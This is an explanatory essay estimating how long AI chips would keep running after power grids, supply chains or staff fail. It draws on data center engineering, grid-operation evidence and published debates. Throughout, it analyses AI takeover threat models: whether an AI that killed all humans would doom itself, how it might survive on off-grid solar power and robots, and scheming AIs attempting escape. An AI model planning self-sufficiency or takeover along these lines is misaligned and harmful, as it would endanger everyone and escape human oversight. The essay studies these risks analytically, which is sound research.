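# How long AI compute keeps running after infrastructure collapses

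## Why the delay matters, and what a data center needs to run

Artificial intelligence systems run on specialized chips, which companies install by the thousands in data centers, large buildings with heavy electrical and cooling equipment. People supply and repair these buildings, and many more run the power plants, pipelines and factories that the data centers depend on. An AI that brought down the society maintaining its chips would therefore lose the chips too, but not immediately. Batteries last minutes, stored fuel lasts longer, and a chip can run for years before it wears out. Published guesses at the whole delay range from days to decades.

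Lag is the time from an infrastructure failure until running compute falls below a stated level. Running compute means the chips that, at a given moment, have power and cooling and can execute an AI model. The definition needs a stated level because chips stop at different times. Half of them might stop in the first week, while one solar-powered machine might keep running for years.

### Why killing everyone might doom the AI

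The delay matters because of an argument Jeffrey Heninger made in a post for AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI. In 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, wrote that losing a conflict with a powerful AI looks at least as deadly as everyone on Earth dropping dead in the same second. Heninger replies that both sides can lose a conflict. If everyone dropped dead in a society like today's, the AI probably wouldn't survive either.

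His reasons are mostly about upkeep. Data centers take electricity from a grid whose power plants are run by people. Many parts of this system can break, and somebody has to make the replacements. The chips (graphics processing units, or GPUs) wear out within years, and making them requires one of the most complicated supply chains ever built. Only a few firms can do each step, the steps happen in different parts of the world, and much of the know-how is unwritten and learned through apprenticeship.

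Heninger grants that a very capable AI might learn to do all this itself, but it would have to practice first, since otherwise its future would depend on skills it had never tried. Robots with hands as good as ours would help, but they would not come with the skills. Practice would also make the AI easier to catch, because people would notice an AI running a chip factory or its own electric grid far more easily than one lying about its goals. Heninger also doubts that the AI could coerce or persuade the skilled workers instead. It would need the cooperation of all the relevant people across the globe, which is harder than winning over a small group of its own choosing.

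Readers pushed back when the post appeared on the forum LessWrong as *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself* (TAI stands for transformative AI). One commenter objected that an AI able to kill everyone instantly must, by assumption, have already secured its independence. Another reply was that the AI might keep some people at work, perhaps for generations, or inherit enough automated industry to have years to learn how to repair it. A reader of the AI Impacts version said that a power-seeking AI obviously needs people for more than zero days, and that the interesting question is how many more.

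Heninger's conclusion holds if the chips stop before the AI has learned to do without people. If they stop three days after the collapse, nearly everything has to be ready beforehand, and that preparation would be conspicuous. An AI whose chips kept running for ten years could do much of its learning after the collapse, when nobody is left to notice.

In *Self-sufficient AI* (January 2026), Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation organization METR, defined the end point of that learning as a self-sufficient AI population. This is a set of AI systems together with the physical infrastructure they need: chips, the industry that makes and powers them, and robots that can build and maintain that industry. The population is self-sufficient if the AIs could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely after every human suddenly died. This definition requires growth as well as upkeep, but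 only upkeep matters for the lag. It also requires the AIs to have the necessary infrastructure in place, beyond knowing how to run it. Cotra points out that an AI might know how to run a power plant and still struggle to build the necessary robots quickly enough if humans had been doing the physical work until they died. Cotra writes that AIs that killed everyone before reaching self-sufficiency "would be taking themselves down with us".

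In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes about AI, debated when AI might become self-sufficient. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. Lee gave it less than a 10% chance within twenty years, and his median estimate was fifty years. Both think today's systems fall well short of self-sufficiency.

Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research institute RAND, also describes an AI's dependence on people in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* His team asked whether an AI could cause human extinction with nuclear weapons, pathogens or climate change. One of the four capabilities it would need is the ability to keep running without human support. It would need this even if it didn't care about its own survival, because some people would survive the first attack, and killing them would take further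 action after society had begun to collapse. If its chips stopped soon after the collapse, the AI could run out of time to finish.

### Goal horizon

Heninger's argument assumes that the AI has long-term goals and therefore values survival as a means of pursuing them. He does not find it obvious that the AI would have such goals, and he says his argument would not be relevant if it didn't. He adds that the usual case for expecting an AI to kill everyone would also be weaker, because an AI without long-term goals has less reason to seize as many resources as it can.

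The effect of the delay depends on an AI's goal horizon, which is how far into the future outcomes still affect its choices. Suppose chips keep running for three days after infrastructure collapses. One AI cares only about what happens today, and another cares about everything up to this time next year. Each can take an action that benefits it this afternoon but also brings down the society around it. The first AI will have working chips until midnight whether it acts or not, and it doesn't care about the shutdown on day three, so the shutdown gives it no reason to hold back. The second AI would lose about 362 days of running compute, so the action is worthwhile only if the afternoon's gain is enormous or the AI expects to get the power back on.

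This does not mean that the first AI wants the collapse. It merely lacks one deterrent, and if the action gained it nothing today it would have no reason to act. The second AI's restraint has a limit as well, since it depends on the AI's needing to be running in order to get what it wants. An AI whose goal was simply that everyone should die might accept three days as plenty. Heninger allows for this when he compares the case to murder-suicide among humans. (Working out the exact threshold takes more care, because an AI may discount the future gradually and may not know the lag.)

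Training is one possible source of a short horizon. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, a report on whether AIs might fake good behavior to gain power later, defines an episode roughly as "the temporal horizon that the training process actively pressures the model to optimize over", which he warns can differ from what people normally call an episode in training. An AI that wants only the reward counted over that period has a goal horizon no longer than the episode. Carlsmith notes that such an AI could still attempt an escape or a takeover to get its reward, especially if the episode is long. Training can also produce goals that extend past the episode, so the episode's length does not determine an AI's goal horizon.

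### How electricity gets to the chips

The lag depends on the equipment. A large AI site takes its main power from the grid, its own plant, or both. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, which will need about as much electricity as Seattle, starts on power generated on site from natural gas and connects to the grid later to expand its supply. Sites that start with their own power almost always join the grid eventually, so nearly all have a substation close by. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for finding data centers in satellite images uses substations as one of the signs.

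From the utility entrance, current passes through transformers, which change its voltage, and switchgear, the heavy switches and breakers that route it and isolate faults. It then passes through the uninterruptible power supply (UPS) and the power distribution units that feed individual servers. IEEE's *Data Center Power* describes this chain, with backup generators in parallel. Servers stop the instant they lose power, according to MEP Academy's *How data centers work*, but a generator needs time to start, so the UPS supplies power from its batteries until then. The generators usually burn diesel, and one site in Anthropic's Project Rainier has plans for 238 of them. In the United States, air-pollution rules mostly limit diesel generators to short emergencies. Epoch AI estimates that generators at gigawatt scale could reach the threshold for major permits within a few hours of running.

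The chain ends at the rack, a metal cabinet that holds computers, network switches, power supplies and often, as IFP describes, its own backup batteries. Nvidia's NVL72 rack holds 72 GPUs in a cabinet a little over two meters tall and draws more than 100 kilowatts, compared with about 10 for a rack in an ordinary data center.

Much of a site's electricity never reaches a chip. Servers account for around 60% of electricity demand in modern data centers on average, while cooling accounts for anywhere from about 7% at efficient large sites to over 30% at less efficient corporate ones (IEA, *Energy demand from AI*). Chips are only one part of a server, and *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) puts their share at less than half of an AI data center's power. Switching off chips can therefore extend the lag slightly more than the chips' own power savings would, because a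 site with half its chips off has less heat to remove and also saves some cooling power.

### How heat gets out

Nearly all the electricity that goes into a chip comes out as heat. Air carries heat too poorly to cool densely packed racks, so modern AI sites pump liquid coolant through metal plates mounted on the chips. The coolant leaves the rack and passes its heat to a separate water loop, which carries the heat out of the computer room to a chiller, a large refrigeration machine.

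Data centers differ in how their chillers get rid of heat. A water-cooled chiller moves the heat into another water loop that runs to an outdoor cooling tower, where some of the water evaporates and carries the heat away, so the site needs a steady supply of water. An air-cooled chiller blows outside air over its coils and uses far less water, so its site can mostly do without that supply. Both need electricity for pumps and refrigeration. *The Many-Body Problem of the Data Centre* (Korecki and Carissimo, 2026) gives the optimal range for the room as 18 to 27°C, with humidity between 40% and 60%.

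### People and spare parts

Inside the building, technicians swap failed components, service the chillers and generators, and take delivery of fuel. Korecki and Carissimo compare the steady replacement of parts to the way a body replaces its cells, and observe that a data center cannot yet reproduce itself without people. Yamakawa (2024), in *The Path to Self-Sustaining AI*, lists 21 technologies that AI systems would need to take over this work, including self-diagnosis, self-repair, the supply of spare parts and control of the physical environment. The paper also suggests that full independence could take more than a century at current technology levels, but this estimate is less useful than the list because it relies on difficulty ratings generated by language models.

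Most of the labor happens outside the data center. Lee's examples in his debate with Cotra include mining, climbing poles to replace fiber-optic cable and moving through crawl spaces to connect it. He argues that even if a robot does 99% of such a job, a person still has to be on site for the last 1%, for example at a mine in Chile.

Replacement parts also come from suppliers scattered across the economy. Advanced AI chips come largely from TSMC in Taiwan, and Cotra and Lee discuss what would happen if every semiconductor worker vanished but the machines and textbooks remained. Lee thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that AI systems may by then have trained on the workers' unwritten knowledge, or may learn fast enough by trial and error. Electrical parts are already slow to arrive. Waits for transformers and cables doubled in three years,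 according to an IEA finding reported in NS Energy's *Energy and AI key findings from the IEA*, and supplies of gas turbines, advanced chips and other computer components have also tightened over the past year (IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*). After a collapse, a site would have only the spares on its shelves and whatever it could strip from idle machines.

| What the chips need | How it runs out or breaks | What normally prevents that |
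|---|---|---|
| Grid electricity | Power plants lose fuel or operators; lines and substations fail | Plant operators, fuel deliveries, line crews |
| On-site gas power | Gas stops arriving; turbines wear | Pipeline operators, turbine mechanics |
| UPS batteries | They discharge, and they age | Recharging; new batteries |
| Diesel generators | The tanks empty; engines fail | Fuel trucks, mechanics |
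| Transformers, switchgear, distribution units | Faults and worn parts cut off a room or a site | Electricians, replacement units |
| Coolant pumps, chillers, fans | Leaks, clogs and motor failures | Technicians, spare parts |
| Cooling water, where towers evaporate it | Supply stops and storage runs dry | Water utilities |
| Servers and network equipment | Chips, memory, power supplies and switches fail one at a time | Technicians, new hardware |
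| Outside data links | Cables break; relay equipment loses power | Cable crews |

The items in the first, second and fourth rows all supply electricity, so they can substitute for one another for a time. Nothing can substitute for cooling, so a site with full fuel tanks but a failed chiller still has to shut down most of its racks. The items also depend on one another. Water utilities' pumps and many gas pipeline compressors run on electricity, so a grid failure can affect even a site that draws no power from the grid.

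## Choosing the failure and the survival level

Any estimate of how long AI compute would outlast a collapse depends on the choice of trigger, which is the failure that starts the clock, and survival level, which is how much compute must still run to count as survival. Suppose the grid fails across a whole continent but everyone there is unharmed. After a few days, most of the continent's AI chips may be off, while one university still runs a single server from a small generator. "A few days" is then a correct answer for the continent's data centers but much too short for the server. Both answers would be different if the grid had stayed up and the technicians had vanished instead.

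### What fails

A storm, a software fault or a fuel shortage can take down a grid while everyone who works on it survives. Data centers then fall back on batteries, generators or their own power plants. At first they lack only energy, and people can still deliver fuel and work on restarting the grid. The size of the outage also matters, because losing a region with a fifth of the world's AI chips can't by itself cut the number running worldwide to half, however long the outage lasts.

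The supply of parts can also stop while the grid stays up, for instance if a war closed Taiwan's chip factories. At first, nothing changes inside a data center. Technicians replace failed components with spares, and later with parts taken from machines they sacrifice. Running compute shrinks only as fast as the hardware wears out, so half the fleet, or a large cluster, keeps running longer than under any other failure considered here.

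An epidemic or an evacuation could keep technicians out of data centers while power companies and suppliers carry on. The right spare part may then sit on a shelf ten meters from the machine that needs it, with nobody to fit it. Software can move work away from a broken server, so single failures do little harm at first, but it can't unclog a pump. (If the operators of power plants stay away too, the grid will eventually fail as well, and the case becomes the next one.)

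Most of the writing on this subject, including Heninger's post for AI Impacts, assumes that everyone dies. That means losing staff, suppliers and the grid together, although power plants may run unattended for a while. The lag is measured from the deaths, so it includes that time. An estimate that assumes the grid fails immediately will be shorter, and for an ordinary data center the difference is roughly how long the plants would have kept running.

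### How much has to keep running

Half the fleet means half of the AI computing power running when the failure struck. This level depends on ordinary sites, because one unusual site with its own dam adds almost nothing to the total. One large cluster means, say, 100,000 chips in one place that can work together on a single task. This level holds as long as any such cluster still runs, so it can depend on a single unusual site. The lowest level is one machine running one copy of the AI, and it depends on the best-placed machine in the world.

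The last machine to fail would far outlast the typical one even if every machine were identical. If *N* machines fail independently and at a constant rate, with a mean time to failure of *m*, half of them will have failed after *m* × ln 2, or about 0.69*m*. The last one fails, on average, after *m* × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*N*), which is close to *m* × (ln *N* + 0.58). For a million machines, that is about 14.4*m*, or roughly twenty times as long as it takes half of them to fail. If *m* were five years, half the machines would fail within about three and a half years, and the last would run for about 72 years on average.

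The 72-year figure shouldn't be taken literally, because chips eventually fail at a higher rate as they age, and their failures aren't independent. A site that loses power loses all its machines at once (a common-cause failure). For such failures, the number to use in the formula is closer to the number of separately powered sites. With 100 sites, the last one runs for about 7.5 times as long as it takes half of them to fail.

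A low survival level also allows a load cut, which means running fewer chips so that supplies last longer. A site with enough diesel for two days at full load would, in theory, have enough for 200 days at 1% of that load. The real figure would be lower, because large generators burn fuel inefficiently when nearly idle and need servicing long before 200 days. A site that has to keep half its chips running can make the same fuel last only about four days.

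The table below shows which resource would run out or break first for each combination of trigger and survival level. The entries are inferences from what each failure leaves working, and most have no real case to check them against.

| Trigger | Half the fleet | One large cluster | One machine, one copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid lost, people alive | Diesel stored at sites that rely on the grid | Fuel deliveries, or pipeline gas at a site with its own plant | Hardly anything, since a small generator or some solar panels will do |
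| Parts supply lost, grid up | Spare parts and replacement servers | Parts stripped from other sites | Compatible chips that still work |
| Data-center staff absent, grid and suppliers up | Working cooling and power equipment | The backup units for that equipment | The machine's own fan, pump or power supply |
| All at once | Grid power, then stored diesel | Power from whichever suitable plant runs longest unattended | Batteries and power electronics of an off-grid solar supply, or the machine itself |

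For half the fleet, losing everyone can be less disruptive at first than losing the grid. If power plants ran unattended for three days, a typical data center would run normally for those three days before needing its diesel generators. If the grid fails while everyone is alive, the generators start within minutes. For one large cluster, losing the grid is probably less disruptive than losing everyone, because people can keep sending fuel trucks to an important site and can eventually restart the grid.

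The right-hand column depends heavily on preparation. Once the network is down, a machine can run a copy of an AI only if the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) are in local storage. The machine also needs a power source that works without the grid, which few machines have today.

### The argument over "soon after"

In 2024 Nikola Jurkovic, who writes about AI safety, made much the same argument as Heninger in a short note on LessWrong. He wrote that if a misaligned AI (one whose goals conflict with ours) killed everyone, its electricity would fail "soon after". The essayist Gwern flatly disagreed and asked how soon he meant.

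Gwern's own answer depended on the equipment. Nuclear and hydroelectric plants could run by themselves for weeks or months. Solar panels would last indefinitely with nobody tending them, as would radioisotope generators, which make small amounts of electricity from the heat of radioactive decay. Gwern also thought it a mistake to assume that AIs would do nothing while the grid crashed. They could stockpile energy beforehand, shut equipment down in an orderly way, and run much of the grid through the networked devices already attached to it. An AI in an Amazon data center connected directly to a gigawatt nuclear plant, for example, would have little reason to care about the rest of the American grid. The AIs would need only one working site, and there are many candidates around the world.

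This is a strong case for the bottom row of the table at its two lower survival levels. The power plants and the Amazon site belong under one large cluster, and the solar panels under one machine. However, "indefinitely" overstates how long a solar supply would last, because the inverters and batteries usually wear out before the panels do, and whether a reactor would run for weeks without its operators is open to dispute. Gwern also thought it would help that the grid would have no people left to serve. A commenter in another LessWrong discussion similarly argued that refueling power plants could wait, possibly for a long while, if everything except the data centers stopped drawing power. But a sudden drop in demand can knock power plants offline.

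Jurkovic replied that he didn't think he disagreed with any of this. He had been thinking of days or weeks, and he granted that months seemed "pretty plausible too". He had been arguing against a weak version of the takeover story, in which an AI kills people with no way to maintain its own infrastructure.

Jurkovic's original guess is still a good one for half the fleet, though. Most AI chips sit in data centers that depend on the grid and keep diesel to cover short outages, so a dam that powers one distant cluster doesn't help them. Jurkovic also had a bigger operation in mind than a machine running on a solar panel. He thought an AI trying to survive would probably need at least one data center, a plant to power it, a factory for making robots, and several dozen robots as capable as people. He and Gwern were therefore partly estimating different things, and he could accept Gwern's estimate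 of months while keeping his own estimate of days or weeks for the typical site.

The longest estimates in the thread are for chips. Jurkovic imagined himself uploaded into any computer he liked, with everyone dead and 10,000 robots under his control. He thought it would still be hard to last more than a few years and eventually build new GPUs. Gwern asked why all the robots should break beyond repair in that time, and thought the need for new GPUs might be centuries away. As Gwern understood it, half of all semiconductors would still work after several decades, especially if they sat idle. After a century, there would probably be billions of GPUs and ordinary processors that worked with little or no repair. Millions of new ones would also be in warehouses or in transit when the people died.

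Heninger had estimated that a GPU lasts only about 5 to 7 years. His figure conflicts with Gwern's less than it seems to, because Heninger was describing chips in service and Gwern was counting a worldwide stock, much of it switched off.

A stock of idle chips isn't a lag, however. A GPU in a sealed box is a spare part, and it becomes running compute only when someone unpacks it, plugs it in and gives it power and cooling. Gwern's decades therefore fit best in the row where the parts supply has failed but the grid and the technicians remain. If everyone is dead, the same chips are useful only to an AI that already has robots and electricity. (Other commenters thought an AI might build whatever machines it lacked within weeks or months, which is a claim about rebuilding and leaves the lag itself unchanged.)

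### The argument over two weeks

Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, had a similar argument in 2025 in the comments under one of his LessWrong posts. He had written that an AI could recover from the loss of the grid if it had at least one solar-powered chip and one remotely operated robot that could build more robots and scavenge more hardware. A commenter objected that the robots and chips depend on modern industry and would stop working within weeks or months without it.

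Byrnes asked what exactly would break. He proposed a case in which everyone dies at once, leaving an AI as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann running on a single chip, with a solar panel and two robots. Solar cells can work for 30 years, he wrote, and people report GPUs lasting for decades. An AI that couldn't get new chips would take very good care of the old ones, keeping them free of dust and well below their rated temperature. If one robot broke, the other could repair it. The robots wouldn't have to be sophisticated, since students had already built fingerless ones for $20,000 that could vacuum and cook a meal under remote control.

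The commenter answered that the generators would break within weeks or months and that the GPUs would be without power in "at most 2 weeks", and also quoted an estimate that power grids would collapse within days. Byrnes pointed out that he had put solar panels in the story so that the AI wouldn't need a grid. The commenter admitted to having missed this and agreed that an AI with off-grid solar power could survive and even rebuild, though painfully and slowly.

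Byrnes and the commenter were both describing the bottom row of the table. Two weeks is a sensible guess for half the fleet, and the commenter had good reason to care about that level because nearly all of today's AI compute is in large data centers, which a rooftop solar panel can't run. The guess might also hold for one large cluster, if no suitable power plant stays up longer. It doesn't apply to Byrnes's machine, in the bottom right-hand cell, which doesn't depend on the grid. His argument is strong there because it requires only one such machine, and he expected an AI to have many in different places.

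Byrnes granted that installers where he lives wire home solar panels to shut off when the grid goes down. But he thought a resourceful electrical engineer could get around this with car batteries, wire and the electronics already attached to the panel, so his hypothetical AI could too. That seems right if the robots are already in place and running. Without them, the chips in a house may lose power when the grid fails, even if the chips and the solar panels on the roof still work.

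Their agreement about the solar panel didn't settle how much hardware one copy of the AI needs. Byrnes guesses that an AI with human-level ability, thinking at human speed, will need roughly one consumer gaming GPU. The commenter said the two-week figure was based partly on expecting the first transformative AIs to need more compute than that. If the commenter is right, Byrnes's chip can't run a copy, and the smallest machine that could keep the AI running is considerably larger.

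The difference matters a good deal for a solar supply. A powerful gaming GPU draws around 450 watts, while a 400-watt rooftop panel averages perhaps 70 watts over a full day and night. Running the GPU without a break therefore takes six or seven panels and a bank of batteries, plus a few more panels for the rest of the computer. With a single panel and a battery to collect its output, the GPU could run for a little under four hours a day. Running compute would then fall to zero every day, so an estimate for such a machine has to state whether a pause counts as failure. (For an AI whose memory is safely in storage, a pause may cost nothing except time.)

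By the same calculation, an AI that needed a whole NVL72 rack, which draws more than 100 kilowatts, would need over 1,400 panels, not counting power for cooling. Plenty of solar farms are that big, but most feed a grid, and their inverters generally shut down when the grid does. Such a farm would keep the rack running only if someone had already fitted it with batteries and the right inverters.

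## How long the grid lasts without its operators

If everyone died, the first limit on how long most AI chips kept running would be how long the grid ran unattended. Nobody has ever tested this on a large grid. The most detailed estimate, from an engineer's answer to a question about zombies, is about a day.

### What keeps a grid in balance

A grid stores very little electricity compared with what it carries, so its power plants have to produce almost exactly what customers use from one second to the next. The generators in most large plants spin in step with one another. Their speed sets the grid's frequency, which is 60 hertz (cycles per second) in North America and 50 in Europe. When customers use more than the plants produce, the difference comes out of the energy of the spinning machines, and they slow down. The frequency *f* then changes at roughly

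d*f*/d*t* = *f*₀ × Δ*P* / (2 × *H* × *S*)

where *f*₀ is the normal frequency, Δ*P* is production minus demand, and *S* is the combined capacity of the generators that are running. *H* is the number of seconds for which the energy stored in their rotation could supply that full capacity. Suppose a grid with 100 gigawatts of generators and an *H* of 4 seconds suddenly loses 5 gigawatts of supply. Its frequency starts falling by almost 0.4 hertz per second. In less than a second and a half it would be down by half a hertz, roughly the point at which North American grids start cutting off customers to save the rest.

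No person can react that fast, so the first responses are automatic. Each large turbine has a governor, which senses the falling speed and lets in more steam, water or gas. Computers in a control center then send plants signals every few seconds to raise or lower their output until the frequency is back to normal. Protective relays disconnect a line, plant or block of customers if the current, voltage or frequency there goes outside set limits.

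Voltage needs balancing too, and it varies from place to place. Long lines that carry little current tend to raise it. Generators can lower it, and so can shunt reactors, which are large coils that operators connect to the network.

People do the slower work of deciding which plants will run tomorrow, starting them, answering alarms, bringing in fuel and repairing what breaks. They also make the emergency decisions. When a winter storm froze power plants in Texas in February 2021 and the grid couldn't meet demand, operators had to disconnect customers (Crump, 2022, *How Long Would Society Last During a Total Grid Collapse?*).

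An unattended grid could probably get through a quiet hour. A whole day is much harder because demand rises and falls a lot. Dispatch signals mostly adjust plants that are already running, and many idle plants need somebody to start them.

### Power plants with nobody inside

*When the zombies take over, how long till the electricity fails?* is a reply to a reader's question in the newspaper column The Straight Dope. Una, who wrote it, had spent many months in the control rooms of power plants around the world, and asked other specialists about nuclear plants and gas pipelines. The running times below are Una's, and are based on experience because there have been no tests.

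Coal plants would stop first. Bulldozers push coal from an outdoor pile onto a conveyor, which fills bunkers inside the plant. Full bunkers last from 8 hours to a little over 24, but a plant may start losing power after only 2 to 4 hours, depending on how much coal is in its bunkers and how the coal reaches the burners. A coal plant also produces a critical alarm every 1 to 3 hours on average. Una expected many plants to trip (shut down automatically and disconnect from the grid) within 12 to 18 hours if nobody answered these alarms.

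Gas turbines need less attention. Una had worked at a plant whose simple-cycle turbines, which resemble jet engines, ran essentially unattended for three days at a time. The operators only lowered the output at night and raised it in the morning. Una estimated that combined-cycle plants, which add a steam turbine that runs on the waste heat, would last perhaps a day or two. Both types need gas, and pipelines in most regions would hold their pressure for only 1 to 3 days without people, or less if their own electrical equipment lost power.

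A nuclear plant typically runs for about 500 days between refuelings, but two nuclear operators told Una that a modern North American plant might run unattended for a few days to a week if nothing required an operator to act. Canadian reactors also need crews to replace fuel while they run, and a reactor that misses too many of these changes can't maintain its output.

Hydroelectric plants have few controls, and the water behind a dam can last for weeks or months. Una thought most of these plants would run for days or weeks.

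Wind and solar farms often have no staff on site. A wind turbine stops when it develops a fault that needs a repair or manual reset, so a farm would lose its turbines a few at a time. Solar farms would decline as their inverters failed and dirt built up on the panels. Una gave no times for either, but the equipment would very probably outlast the grid.

Once the grid is down, a power plant can keep running only by islanding, which means supplying customers separately from the grid, and their demand has to match its output. A large coal or nuclear plant that loses the grid may have nothing to supply except its own pumps, and most such plants shut down automatically. A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, so the plant has to start emergency generators to cool it. Gas turbines can island if their controls allow it and their gas supply continues. Hydroelectric plants island most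 easily because they can change their output quickly and many can start without outside power. Most wind and solar farms can't island because their inverters shut down with the grid. RMI, an energy research organization, has argued for more microgrids, small networks designed to supply themselves, because it considers the American grid fragile.

### The 24-hour estimate

Una expected the grid to fail before its sturdiest plants did. She guessed that scattered blackouts and brownouts (drops in voltage) would begin within 4 to 6 hours, that much of the system would be unstable within 12 hours, and that most of the United States and Canada would be dark within 24. The exceptions would be rare rural areas near hydroelectric plants, and possibly some very small areas with wind or solar power. Una would have been surprised if more than a few abandoned sites still supplied electricity after a week.

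The reason was that failures spread. In the North American blackout of August 2003, more than 265 power plants went down within a few hours, even though operators were trying to stop the spread. But they isolated an island of nearly 6,000 megawatts in western New York, which later helped restart the grid. Una points out that this island wouldn't have formed without the operators.

This estimate is an expert's guess, quoted by the blog Isegoria in September 2004, when coal produced about half of American electricity. If most coal plants tripped within 18 hours, the grid would lose close to half its supply, which would lead almost directly to a blackout within 24 hours. Coal's share has since fallen below a fifth, and gas has replaced much of it. Based on Una's figures for gas plants and pipelines, the grid would last slightly longer today, perhaps one to three days, unless something sets off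 a cascade first.

Una gives far longer times for a gradual collapse that people foresee. Operators could cut off whole districts, split the grid into islands so that one failure wouldn't bring down the rest, and disable alarms that shut plants down for minor reasons. Coal plants stockpile about 45 to 60 days of coal, which might last six months or more at reduced output. Nuclear plants could run for perhaps a year, and hydroelectric plants could run until an essential part wore out. An AI with control of the grid might attempt some of this, as Gwern suggested, but it would still need a way to drive the bulldozers that move the coal.

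### Evidence from staff shortages

Grid operators plan for many staff to be absent at once, but not all of them. Ontario's grid operator, IESO, tells power companies in its *Ontario Pandemic Influenza Plan for Continuity of Electricity Operations* (2020) to prepare for 20%, 30% or 40% of their staff to be missing during the worst week of a pandemic wave, and half those rates for the rest of it. The most severe category is "40% or greater", with no separate plan for anything near 100%. Companies have to work out how long they could put off maintenance and repairs at each level of absence. IESO also expects electricity demand to fall by as much as 10% in a severe pandemic.

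CIDRAP's *Pandemic Influenza, Electricity, and the Coal Supply Chain* (2008), by researchers at the University of Minnesota, gave a gloomier forecast. It concluded that a pandemic would probably break the coal supply chain and could endanger the grid in most of the United States, according to Power Magazine's *Flu Pandemic Could Cause Blackouts*. Most plants have several weeks of coal, so such a failure would be much slower than the one Una described.

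COVID-19 gave utilities a milder test. IEEE Spectrum's *Powering Through the Pandemic* describes operators' worries that mass illness would leave power plants, substations and lines damaged or inoperable. Office workers, who make up as much as 70% of a utility's workforce, worked from home, and many utilities never had to house staff on site, according to IEEE-USA InSight. Control rooms were harder to empty, and Good Morning America reported that 37 employees of New York's grid operator were living in trailers and motor homes at two of its facilities to keep the grid running.

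A grid can evidently run with most of its staff working remotely, as long as a small core stays at the controls. These cases don't test Una's 24-hour figure, because in each one somebody was still there to respond to alarms.

### Iberia, April 2025

The blackout in Spain and Portugal on April 28, 2025 shows how fast a grid can fail once it becomes unstable. *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), published by ENTSO-E, the European association of grid operators, gives the sequence. At 12:32:57, wind and solar plants around Granada producing 355 megawatts disconnected. Nineteen seconds later, Badajoz lost 727 megawatts of solar power, and a second after that, another 928 megawatts disconnected in several provinces. The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco had also disconnected by 12:33:21, 24 seconds after the first loss. The trade publication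 Digital Substation puts the full blackout eight seconds later. Spain lost 25,638 megawatts of demand and Portugal lost 5,900, which was all the demand on their mainland grids.

High voltage caused the collapse. Some of the generators that disconnected had been holding the voltage down, so it rose further and more generators disconnected. The automatic systems that cut off customers when supply falls short did activate, but they couldn't stop this kind of collapse, because cutting off customers reduces the load on the lines, which tends to raise the voltage further.

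Spain had shunt reactors that could have lowered the voltage, but people switched them by hand. At 12:32 about 58% of their capacity was connected, and there was no time to connect the rest. ENTSO-E (2026) attributes the collapse to many interacting factors, including poor voltage control by generators. Earlier that day, operators had damped power swings across the grid, but the steps they took also raised the voltage.

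When the blackout began, no plant had run out of fuel and the control rooms were staffed. EPRI (2025), an electricity research institute, lists 3.4 gigawatts of nuclear and 4.5 gigawatts of hydroelectric power in operation just beforehand, yet the mainland still lost power. How long individual plants can run unattended is therefore only an upper limit on how long their grid lasts.

Blackouts like this are rare on a staffed grid, and this was Europe's worst in more than twenty years. On an unattended grid, manually switched reactors would stay as the last operator left them while demand changed through the night. The loss of solar power after dark seems a more basic problem. According to EPRI, solar panels were producing 20.1 of the 36.5 gigawatts generated in Spain and Portugal at midday that day. By nightfall all of that solar output would have been gone, and somebody would have had to start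 other plants. So even without the cascade, an unattended Iberian grid would probably have failed that evening, although load shedding and hydroelectric plants might have saved parts of it.

### When data centers leave the grid

Data centers can disturb a grid by disconnecting from it suddenly. On July 22, 2026, at 7:56 a.m., a wire pulled loose on a high-voltage line owned by the utility Dominion Energy in Northern Virginia, where data centers are unusually concentrated. Loose or badly tightened bolts had apparently let a joint overheat. The line is part of the grid run by PJM, which serves much of the eastern United States.

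According to preliminary findings in *Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026), relays isolated the fault in two or three cycles, at most a twentieth of a second. The line then reconnected automatically several times, as designed, and tripped again each time. Data centers responded by moving 2,970 megawatts of demand to backup power. This loss of demand raised the voltage, and another 1,099 megawatts of demand left the grid. The net loss was about 3,800 megawatts, almost 4% of PJM's demand, and the frequency rose to 60.092 hertz.

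PJM's operators reduced the output of power plants and restored the balance between supply and demand within nine minutes. Some of the equipment that raises voltage disconnected automatically, and operators switched in reactors to lower the voltage further. The data centers' owners moved their demand back to the grid within half an hour.

The event didn't cause a blackout, but it was larger than the two earlier ones in the area, in July 2024 and February 2025, which involved about 1,500 megawatts each. According to PJM, its Operating Committee chair, Emanuel Bernabeu, said that the fault had cleared normally and that the data centers should have stayed connected. NERC, which writes reliability standards for the North American grid, issued an alert in May 2026, but according to Utility Dive, the alert isn't an enforceable standard. Federal regulators have ordered NERC to file the first enforceable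 rules by the end of the year. Requirements for data centers to stay connected through a voltage dip should follow in 2027.

The event suggests that a grid supplying only data centers would not last longer than one with other customers, because it would depend heavily on loads that can all disconnect within seconds. Without operators, PJM's governors and dispatch signals might have controlled the frequency, but nobody would have switched in the reactors.

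If a site needs a person to switch it back to the grid, one loose wire could leave it running on diesel while the grid still works. Its fuel could then run out before the grid fails.

### Nuclear and hydroelectric plants

Gwern claims that nuclear and hydroelectric plants can run by themselves for weeks or months. That is about right for the better hydroelectric plants, at least if "months" refers to how long the water behind the dam lasts. It looks too long for nuclear plants, since the operators Una consulted expected a week at most. American regulators require licensed operators at a reactor's controls at all times, so there is no record of a longer unattended run to check these estimates against.

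For most plants the difference hardly matters, because the grid around them would fail first. The claim is strongest for a hydroelectric plant that separates cleanly and keeps a steady local demand, like Una's rural exceptions. An AI cluster on such an island might have power for days or weeks after the rest of the continent went dark. (A reactor connected directly to a data center could do the same only if it tolerated losing the grid, which most don't.)

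### Why a dead grid needs people to restart it

A large power plant needs electricity for its pumps, fans and controls before it can produce any. Restarting a grid from nothing, called a black start, therefore begins with a plant that can start alone, such as a hydroelectric plant or a gas turbine with its own small generator. Operators use it to energize a line to a second plant and start that one. They connect customers in blocks small enough to keep the frequency stable, and add lines gradually because lines carrying little or no power raise the voltage. When several separate sections of the grid are running, operators match their frequencies and join them.

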